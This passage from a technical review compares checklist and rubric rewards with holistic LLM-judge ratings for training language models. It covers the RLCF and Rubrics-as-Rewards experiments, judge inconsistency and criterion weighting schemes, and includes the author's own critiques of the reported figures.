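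$$P(\text{judge chooses A}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k a_k\Big)$$

Here $a_k$ records which of the two answers, A or B, the judge found to have more of attribute $k$. The fitted weight of that attribute is $w_k$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Each judge has its own weights and constant.

For the 19 judges in this analysis, a weighted sum of the attributes predicted 82.2% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, ranging from 71.8% for the least predictable judge to 87.0% for the most. The remaining choices could reflect patterns among the attributes, qualities missing from the list or inconsistency, and the fit alone doesn't show how much each contributes. If much of the remainder is inconsistency, replacing the judge with the sum would lose little.

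The fitted weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Cao and colleagues also fitted each judge's choices to the majority's attribute comparisons instead of the judge's own. This predicted the choices almost as well (82.0%), and the weights still differed between judges. Implicit aggregation therefore applies priorities that depend on which model is the judge.

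Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, counting only those where each judge gave the same result after the two answers swapped places. Without that filter, judges agreed about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on overall choices (76.7%). Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy.

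Cao and colleagues then tried to make the judges' choices match reference labels more often. These labels came from people, other models or benchmarks. For each source, they used training labels to find the six attributes with the largest weights. In "rubric prompting", a judge received these six attributes as criteria and chose the better answer itself. In "reweighting", the judge compared the answers on each of the six separately, and a logistic regression fitted to the training labels combined the comparisons. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the labels on 11,765 held-out pairs.

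| Judge | Rubric-free judgment | Rubric prompting, 6 attributes | Weighted sum, same 6 | Weighted sum, all 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 72.0 |

The first three columns of figures show rubric-free judgment, implicit aggregation and explicit aggregation, applied here to pairs of answers. Naming the six attributes raised every judge's accuracy, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Using the weighted sum instead added another 1.8 to 2.8 points for three judges and made no difference for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the four without a rubric.

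The second gain may not have come from mechanical combination alone. The regression learned from thousands of labels how much weight to give each attribute, while the rubric only named the attributes. The sum also used separate comparisons for each attribute, made in both orders, so the judge assessed each one more carefully. An equally weighted sum of the six attributes, each with the correct sign, would be a fairer comparison with the rubric prompt because it would not use fitted weights.

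When fine-tuned on the same labels, using the full training set, the judges beat the 87-attribute sum in three of four cases, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The labels must therefore reflect something that one fixed set of weights per source can't capture, such as better readings of the attributes or priorities that change with the question. With only 256 labels per source, the sum beat the fine-tuned judges in all four cases. With 32, it did slightly worse than the unmodified judge in two, as one would expect when a regression has too few labels for the number of weights it must fit.

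### Errors in the separate verdicts

Explicit aggregation assumes that the verdict on each criterion depends only on the answer and that criterion. Judging each criterion in a separate call comes closest to meeting this assumption, but judging the whole list in one call takes less compute. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods, with up to ten criteria per answer. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict under both methods on 88.7% of criteria, but all verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 73.3% and 8%. Repeated runs under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the disagreement between methods.

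Verdicts also changed when the experimenters reordered the criteria or added others from unrelated conversations. In one example, a judge gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factuality when that was the only criterion, and 2 out of 5 when the list also covered comprehension and readability. This resembles the halo effect in human grading, though here the influence can go in either direction.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. With GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench as the standard, judging the criteria together was more accurate for two of the four judges and less accurate for the other two:

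| Judge | One criterion per call | All criteria in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |

Related criteria may sometimes give the judge useful context. The changes also partly cancel when a formula adds up the scores. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with graded criteria, total scores from the two methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. But those answers were to different questions and vary more than the answers in a GRPO group, so the method could still change which of several similar answers scores highest.

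Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, made the same comparison with newer judges and human labels, using 5,003 pairs of a piece of work and a criterion from seven benchmarks. Their main findings held whether the judge read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. The judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion either way, so the experiment doesn't compare a score calculated from those verdicts with a single overall verdict.

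Errors that judges share may matter more than how many criteria they judge per call. The three language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's main test matched the majority of human raters on 70% to 80% of HealthBench criteria when they judged one criterion at a time. The researchers also tested Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted verdict without writing reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, versus an expected 50% if their errors were independent. Combining verdicts from several such judges would therefore leave most of these errors in the reward.

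The wording of a criterion also partly predicts the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict whether the judge Qwen2.5-7B would mark a criterion as met. Given only the criterion and not the answer, the classifier did better than chance on HealthBench and on a set of research questions.

Any part of a verdict that depends only on the criterion is harmless under GRPO, because every answer to a prompt is graded against the same list and that part cancels out. For example, a demand for an exact dose is harder to meet than a demand for a polite tone, so its wording suggests that most answers will fail it.

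It's more serious if the judge's verdict depends too little on the answer. Bagaria and colleagues had Mistral-7B write two answers for each of 493 HealthBench criteria, one to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of the pairs. When they instead kept the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. Mistral may not always have written the answers as instructed, despite a manual check, and stronger judges would probably do better.

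With a judge this unresponsive, many criteria would add the same points to every answer in a GRPO group. The few criteria whose verdicts varied would then determine which answers training reinforces, even if the rubric's author gave them little weight.

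## Training experiments that compare the two rewards

A judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may still train a worse policy, because training keeps producing new answers. A direct test is to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare the results. Two papers from 2025 did this for checklists, one with preference tuning and the other with GRPO.

### Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback

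Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the RLCF method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They produced a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first attempted each instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read these attempts, which varied in quality, and listed the ways an answer could fail. It wrote each item as a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to make a sentence with the word "dense", the questions are whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

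In early runs, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added an item to every list. It has a weight of 100 and requires a direct response in a suitable tone, without irrelevant material.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72B model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and did so 25 times to reduce noise. If a program could check the item exactly, such as a required number of commas, the 72B model also wrote that program. With $\bar{g}_j$ for the mean of the 25 scores on item $j$ and $v_j$ for the program's result (0 or 100), the answer's score on that item is

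$$s_j = \begin{cases} \bar{g}_j & \text{without a program} \\ (\bar{g}_j + v_j)/2 & \text{with a program} \end{cases}$$

The answer's total is the weighted average of these scores. RLCF then kept the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one item, labeled the answer with the higher total as better, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

For comparison, Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same policy on labels from four other scorers. In one control, the same 72B judge gave each answer 25 overall scores from 0 to 100, without a checklist. In another, based on UltraFeedback, the judge rated instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty separately and averaged the four ratings. The other two scorers were trained reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B.

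The first three benchmarks in the table test how well a model follows detailed instructions. IFEval uses programs to check constraints such as format, and InFoBench measures the share of requirements that an answer meets. The FollowBench figure is the hard satisfaction rate, which counts an answer only if it meets every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the policy's whole answer to one from GPT-4. Their scores are adjusted for style or length.

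| Source of the training labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| 72B judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
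| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Two of these figures are uncertain. The paper reports Skywork's IFEval average as 76.0, but the four scores it is based on average 76.4. It also reports 72.6 on FollowBench for the four general qualities, but the scores at the five difficulty levels average 70.1.

### What the same judge did without a checklist

Training with RLCF beat training on a single overall score on all five benchmarks, by 8.0 points on InFoBench and 5.0 on FollowBench. The 72B judge wrote the checklists itself, so they contained no knowledge from a stronger model. However, part of the lead arose because training on the single score made the policy worse on four of the five benchmarks. On InFoBench, that decline accounts for 2.0 of the 8.0 points.

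One published example suggests why the single score did so badly. The judge graded two translations into Spanish, one correct and the other a string of fragments in several languages, and gave both 100. With the checklist, the same judge gave the correct translation 95 and the fragments 0. The program, like the single score, gave the fragments full marks.

This experiment compares rubric-free judgment with explicit aggregation, so the criteria and the method of combining them change together. The control was probably not entirely rubric-free, because its prompt was nearly identical to the one for scoring checklist items, which opens with three general criteria.

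The programs account for some of RLCF's lead on FollowBench. Without them, the policy scored 73.8, still 3.5 points above the control. But when Viswanathan and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, removing the programs raised its FollowBench score from 51.7 to 55.3.

RLCF also used far more computation, because its judge gave 25 scores per checklist item while the control gave 25 per answer. Using only three scores per item reduced the grading time from 92 hours to 32 on a machine with eight GPUs. The policy then did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but its gains on FollowBench became less consistent. Selecting pairs by the difference in total score worked about as well as RLCF's original method, unless the filter discarded most of the data.

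The control with four general qualities adds up separate ratings, as RLCF does, but uses the same criteria for every prompt. This helps separate the effect of splitting up the judgment from the effect of specific criteria. The control beat the single score by 3.5 points on Arena-Hard and 5.3 on AlpacaEval, while RLCF beat the single score by 4.0 and 3.7. A few generic ratings therefore did about as well as a tailored checklist on these general benchmarks. The tailored checklist did better on detailed instructions, with 84.1 against 80.0 on InFoBench. The four-quality and single-score controls also used different prompts and rating scales, so splitting up the judgment may not explain the whole difference between them.

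RLCF had mixed results against trained reward models. Skywork beat it on both general benchmarks, leading on AlpacaEval by 4.4 points with the length adjustment and 8.6 without it. But training with Skywork made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. RLCF was the only method that improved all five scores, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. Viswanathan and colleagues also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct with RLCF.

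### Accurate rewards that train worse policies

RLCF's checklist scores did worse than the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The better answer got the higher checklist score on 88.5% of the reasoning prompts and 71.4% of the safety prompts, compared with 98.1% and 93.0% for Skywork. On difficult chat questions, the checklist scores were right 80.7% of the time, between ArmoRM's 76.8% and Skywork's 89.9%. Yet training with the checklists produced the better policy on all three tests of detailed instructions.

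The choice of benchmarks partly explains why the more accurate reward did not always train the better policy. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), RewardBench takes many of its pairs from AlpacaEval and a similar chat benchmark. Skywork's policy won on AlpacaEval, so the more accurate reward trained the better policy for general chat. RewardBench also tests refusals of unsafe requests, which none of the five training benchmarks was designed to measure.

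RewardBench's answers also come from many different models, while a reward in training has to rank answers from a single policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared benchmark scores with training results using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Reward models that didn't match the policy or its training prompts could score high on the benchmark and still produce weaker policies. Among six that did match, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top reward models.

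Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a reward model gives three likely answers scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect, but it barely separates them, so training has little to work with. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

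$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is over answers $y$ that the initial policy $\pi$ writes to a prompt $x$. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. A less accurate reward with wider gaps can therefore train a better policy in the same time. The gaps also depend on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

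Viswanathan and colleagues cite this work, but it can't fully explain their result. The theorem covers methods that increase the average reward directly, while DPO uses only the label for which answer in a pair is better. The size of the gap between their scores matters only for deciding which pairs to keep. The result should therefore depend on how often the scorer is right on those pairs, which RewardBench doesn't measure.

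### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested checklists with GRPO. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, and each prompt's checklist had 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o wrote the medical checklists, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the science ones.

The experiments included two other rewards besides the plain rating and the implicit and explicit versions of the rubric reward. In Reference-Likert, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer. RaR-Predefined adds up equally weighted verdicts on four criteria that are the same for every prompt: correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness.

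The implicit version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues report that it improved on the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, in relative terms. It also beat Reference-Likert by a small but consistent margin. RaR-Predefined did worse than the versions with tailored rubrics, which is unsurprising on HealthBench, where each conversation has its own criteria.

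The implicit version also beat the explicit one. This is the only comparison in either paper that keeps the criteria the same and changes how they are combined, and the result is the opposite of what the psychologists found. HealthBench's scoring can't explain the result, because it uses a weighted sum, which should have favoured the explicit version.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune. A yes-or-no verdict also gives no credit to an answer that nearly meets a criterion, while a judge rating the answer overall can give partial credit.

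The wording of the pitfall items may have hurt the explicit version too. The formula adds 0.9 when an answer meets a pitfall item, which assumes the item describes good behaviour, such as "avoids misinformation". But the instructions for writing medical rubrics require pitfall items to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the one in the bicarbonate rubric describes an omission. If such items went into the sum unchanged, an answer would earn points for making the mistake. A judge reading the whole list could infer from the label "Pitfall" that the item describes something to avoid. Pitfalls make up 13% of the medical criteria, enough to affect many rewards.

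### A rubric, a reference answer, or both

In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards here used implicit aggregation, so the experiment tests the value of the criteria and not of a formula. Four of the results show how rubrics and reference answers work separately and together:

| What guides the judge's overall rating | No reference answer | Reference answer |
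|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that writes the rubric sees the reference answer, while the judge sees the rubric but not the answer. The policy scored 34.8% when trained with rubrics from physicians and 20.4% when fine-tuned to imitate the expert answers.

Compared with the plain rating, a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12.0. The combined gain is well below the sum of the separate gains, so the rubric and the reference seem to help the judge in some of the same ways. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric reward significantly surpassed Reference-Likert, but its lead of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to support this claim.

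The rubric therefore adds less than the full 12.0 points. Its advantage is 4.2 points when both rewards use a reference answer. Turning the reference into criteria still seems worthwhile, perhaps because a judge comparing two long texts can miss a difference that it would catch with a list of criteria.

Two papers from 2026 describe designs that separate these effects further. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Qwen3-14B rates every answer using either a reference answer or a rubric that it wrote from that reference, so both rewards come from the same model and the same reference answer. *ActReview*, which trains models to write peer reviews, compares tailored rubrics with a fixed rubric for each task and with a direct judge that uses fixed dimensions. The fixed rubric helps show whether a benefit comes from having any rubric or from tailoring it to the case.

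### Knowledge from stronger models

A rubric from a strong model may contain medical knowledge that the judge lacks. To test how much the writer matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench with rubrics from several models, none of which saw a reference answer:

| Model that wrote the rubrics | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
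| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

Even with rubrics written by the 7B model, the policy scored 8.0 points higher than the 23.9% it reached with the plain rating. The 7B model is about the same size as the policy, so the gain can't come mainly from a stronger model's medical knowledge.

In a similar test of RLCF, the 72B model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, without seeing the small models' attempts. The policy trained with these checklists scored 84.3 on InFoBench, about the same as with the full method. On FollowBench, it gained only 1.4 points over the starting model, compared with 3.9 for the full method, and on IFEval it fell slightly below the starting model. The attempts probably revealed mistakes that the 72B model would not have predicted from the instruction.

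Both methods used a judge stronger than the policy, which Viswanathan and colleagues list as a limitation. These experiments therefore don't show how well a checklist works when the policy is as capable as its judge.

### Training and testing on checklists

InFoBench and FollowBench score answers against lists of requirements, as HealthBench does, so they may also favour checklist training. This bias can't explain all the gains, because RLCF also beat training with a single score from the same judge on the two benchmarks that compare whole answers. It also can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where the policy gets credit only for choosing the right option.

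However, the rubric's advantage was much smaller in a test on Gunjal and colleagues' synthetic medical data. They trained policies with four different judges, each with and without a rubric:

| Judge during training | With rubric (implicit) | Plain rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
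| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rubric added 2.6 points here, compared with 12.0 when the training prompts came from HealthBench. A close match between training and test would explain some of the difference, though the experiments may differ in other ways. Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics make results depend less on the judge's size, but the evidence is thin, since the scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without. They did not run controlled tests for reward hacking, which later audits of checklist training looked for.

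### Newer and larger models

Two papers from 2026 compare checklists with holistic rewards on newer policies. In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a checklist reward and improved its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8%, a larger gain than holistic reward models or older checklist methods produced. RLCF had lost to Skywork in an earlier comparison of this kind. Cook and colleagues give more weight to items that distinguish between the candidate answers, so their result may depend on this weighting as well as on the checklists.

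*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones. Training with these rubrics raised the reward by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10–20% for two older rubric methods. These percentages are hard to compare because a stricter rubric gives lower initial scores, which leaves more room to rise. The gains on HealthBench's Hard subset and on BiGGen Bench, a general test of language models, are more informative. The paper also reports that its rubrics did better than rewards from judge models.

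Other recent experiments compare a policy only with its own starting point, so they can't show whether a holistic reward would have done worse. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on held-out rubrics from 26.1% to 71.7%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 41.8%. The same judge graded all three models. It also found improvements on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and on the science test GPQA, none of which uses rubrics. In *RubricArmor* (2026), GRPO with rubrics improved three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on BiGGen Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 with every rubric-generation method tested.

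*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) trained a larger policy, Qwen3.5-27B, with a rubric reward. Training raised the policy's average judge score from 8.46 to 9.51, above Claude Opus 4.6 at 9.37. The same judge had provided the rewards, and the paper warns that the score partly measures successful optimization. The policy also ranked first on all three metrics of a separate causal evaluation, which is better evidence that the advice improved.

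The choice of judge can strongly affect all these comparisons. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' data with five judges and found that the choice of judge alone changed scores substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge, but training improved when they gave confident judges more weight and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The result of comparing checklist and holistic rewards with one judge may therefore not hold with another. In Gunjal and colleagues' test with four judges, the rubric's lead ranged from almost nothing to nearly five points.

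## Equal weights against tuned weights in training rewards

A developer who adds up separate verdicts has to decide how much weight to give each one. The psychologists' results suggest that the weights matter little when the criteria are relevant, are scored in the right direction and don't conflict. A few experiments test this for rubrics, some by training policies and others by scoring fixed answers.

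### Removing the importance labels

To see which parts of a rubric matter, Gunjal and colleagues repeated their HealthBench training with some parts removed, using rubrics that o3-mini had written with a reference answer:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 37.2% |
| No importance labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

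The policy did best without the labels, but a lead of 1.6 points is weak evidence for equal weights. Each row is a single score without a confidence interval. In another of the paper's experiments, apparently with the same set-up, the full rubric scored 35.9%, 1.3 points lower than in this one. Either repeated runs differ by about that much, or the two experiments differed in some unstated way. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the labels raised the score by several points here.

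It's also unclear what removing the labels changed, because Gunjal and colleagues don't specify whether a formula or the judge combined the criteria in this test. Removing the labels makes the weights in a formula equal, but a judge that gives an overall rating loses only a hint about importance and can still weight the criteria unequally.

Even with a formula, the labels could not have changed the totals much. Given the mix of labels in the paper's medical training data, totals weighted by label would correlate at about 0.94 with equally weighted totals if the criteria were uncorrelated and equally hard to meet.

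Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points, more than removing the labels did. RaR-Predefined, the equally weighted list of four generic criteria, also did worse than tailored rubrics, but more likely because of its criteria than its weights. Changing the weights on generic criteria could not add a specific requirement such as the 150 mEq dose in the bicarbonate case.

### Equal points with unequal effects

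Giving every criterion one point doesn't give every criterion the same influence on how answers rank, because criteria that every answer passes or every answer fails don't affect the ranking. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, across three policies and four datasets. With a ten-item rubric, two to five items would typically decide the ranking. If those are all Optional items, giving the Essential items more weight doesn't change the ranking.

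The judge is another source of inequality between criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* examines this for rewards that use the judge's confidence, where the score on a criterion is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". The paper defines the "reward gain" $\Delta_k$ of criterion $k$ as the average score of answers that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. In an equally weighted average of $K$ criteria, meeting criterion $k$ therefore raises the reward by $\Delta_k/K$ on average.

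The gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9, with Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with correct labels for every criterion. A criterion one standard deviation above the average counted about 2.5 times as much as one the same distance below. Some of this spread is noise, because each gain came from the few answers to one prompt. Yes-or-no verdicts have unequal gains too, because a judge makes more mistakes on some criteria than on others.

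In the paper, rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain, an obvious repair, made the rankings worse. The rescaling used the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the reward ordered all the answers correctly. RubricHub-6 has six answers and 16 criteria per prompt, and its labels come from a model's review.

| Judge and dataset | Yes-or-no verdicts | Raw scores | Equalized gains | Clipped scores |
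|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 31.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 2.3 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 62.8 | 84.9 | 79.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 17.2 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 42.1 |

Yes-or-no verdicts do badly here partly because they produce many ties, and a tie between two answers of different quality counts as an error. To explain why equalizing the gains failed, the paper splits the difference between two rewards into three parts:

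$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar{\Delta}(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of criteria that answer $i$ meets, $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if it meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gain. The error $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far the judge's score is from its usual score for answers that meet, or fail, criterion $k$. The first part favours the answer that meets more criteria, and the second favours the answer that meets the high-gain criteria, which may not be the better one. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the second part favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

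Equalizing the gains removes the second part but enlarges the third. A small gain means that the judge barely separates answers that meet the criterion from those that fail it, and dividing by that gain magnifies the judge's errors. In the raw scores, such a criterion automatically has little influence.

The paper's own method, dual-center clipping, limits extreme scores instead. It pools all the scores for one prompt, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and limits every score to the range between the two clusters' medians, so that one very confident verdict can't outweigh several moderate ones. The paper also tested this by training Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each. On WritingBench, the policy scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 after training on probabilities and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. These are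 averages over three runs that differed little, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. All three rewards weighted the criteria equally, so the 6.4-point gap between raw and clipped scores came entirely from how the judge's scores were scaled.

These rankings don't test whether equal weights match the quality of an answer, because the paper defines the right order by the number of criteria met. Another test addresses weights more directly, because it defines the right order by PointRubric's official total, which gives 3 points to "hard" criteria and 1 to "soft" ones. The paper tried ten combinations, pairing each of two judges with five ways of converting their scores. Using the official weights in the reward instead of equal ones raised accuracy in four combinations, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two, and every change was smaller than 2 points. Equal weights therefore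 recovered an order based on unequal weights about as well as the official weights did.

Weights that a small network learned from labeled rankings did better than equal weights in nine of the ten combinations, by 0.4 to 5.2 points. The largest gains were for yes-or-no verdicts, where unequal weights also break ties.

Scores can also bunch together when a program produces them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models on questions about images, and some of their criteria compare a transcription with the correct text. A transcription with one mistake and one with ten can both score above 0.9, so the criterion hardly affects the total. Their method stretches each criterion's scores within the group:

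$$\tilde{s}_i = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The lower limit $\ell$ is 0.5 if every answer reaches a pass threshold and 0 otherwise. The upper limit $u$ is 1 if at least one answer exceeds the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. If all three answers pass, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.78 and 1. The limits prevent rescaling from giving full marks to any answer in a group where every answer fails.

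This stretching resembles the equalizing that made rankings worse in the other paper, but it is less risky when a program computes the score, because a small difference then reflects real mistakes in the answer. It could still magnify a judge's errors on the criteria that need judgment. Across three training datasets, Yu and colleagues' full method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only checkable final answers. The method also includes gates on essential criteria and other changes, so the stretching may account for little of the gain.

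### Counting one quality twice

Two criteria that overlap give extra weight to the quality they share. Suppose a parent asks how often a feverish child can take a medicine, and the rubric has three one-point criteria:

| Criterion | Warm answer, wrong interval | Curt answer, right interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the parent's worry | met | failed |
| Uses a reassuring tone | met | failed |
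| Gives the correct interval between doses | failed | met |
| Total with equal weights | 2 | 1 |
| Total if the first two criteria are merged | 1 | 1 |

Nearly every answer that meets one of the first two criteria also meets the other, so they measure warmth twice. With equal weights, the warm answer wins by a point even though its advice is wrong. Merging the two criteria produces a tie, and any extra weight on the correct interval then makes the useful answer win. Without merging, the interval would need more than twice the weight of each other criterion.

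Splitting broad criteria into narrower ones can create many such overlaps. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* does this with a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet. On the benchmark JudgeBench, this increased the average rubric from 7.4 items to about 20. The method removes items that substantially overlap with others, along with items that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. It then reduces the weight of the remaining correlated items:

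$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criterion scores, which developers can estimate without knowing which answers are better, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The paper calls these "whitened uniform" weights because they are equal after a transformation that removes the correlations. If all criteria have a variance of 1, and two of them correlate at $\rho$ with each other but not at all with the rest, each of those two gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$.

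At a correlation of 0.9, the two items on warmth would each get a weight of 0.73. Their combined weight would fall from 2 to 1.45, but the correct interval would still count for only 1, so the warm answer would still score higher. Even two identical items would have a combined weight of 1.41. The paper derives its approach from an upper bound on the judge's error rate. If every criterion were equally informative, minimizing that bound would require $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The pair would then have a combined weight of 1.05, which nearly removes the double-counting.

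Two criteria can also be correlated without measuring the same thing. For example, careful answers may tend to include both the right dose and the right warning, and this formula would reduce the weight of both even though they are separate merits.

The paper compared the weights by measuring how often the better of two answers got the higher rubric total. The last three columns use the same criteria, from Recursive Rubric Decomposition, and differ only in the weights. PPE is a set of about 10,200 human preferences.

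| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Equal weights | Model-assigned weights | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, PPE | 66.9% | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

Whitened weights scored 2.5 to 3.7 points higher than equal weights, and importance weights assigned by a model scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher. The gain from importance weights is stronger evidence for them than the HealthBench ablation is against them. The JudgeBench results use only 350 pairs, so a 3.3-point gap there is about 12 pairs, but PPE is large enough to make its gaps convincing.

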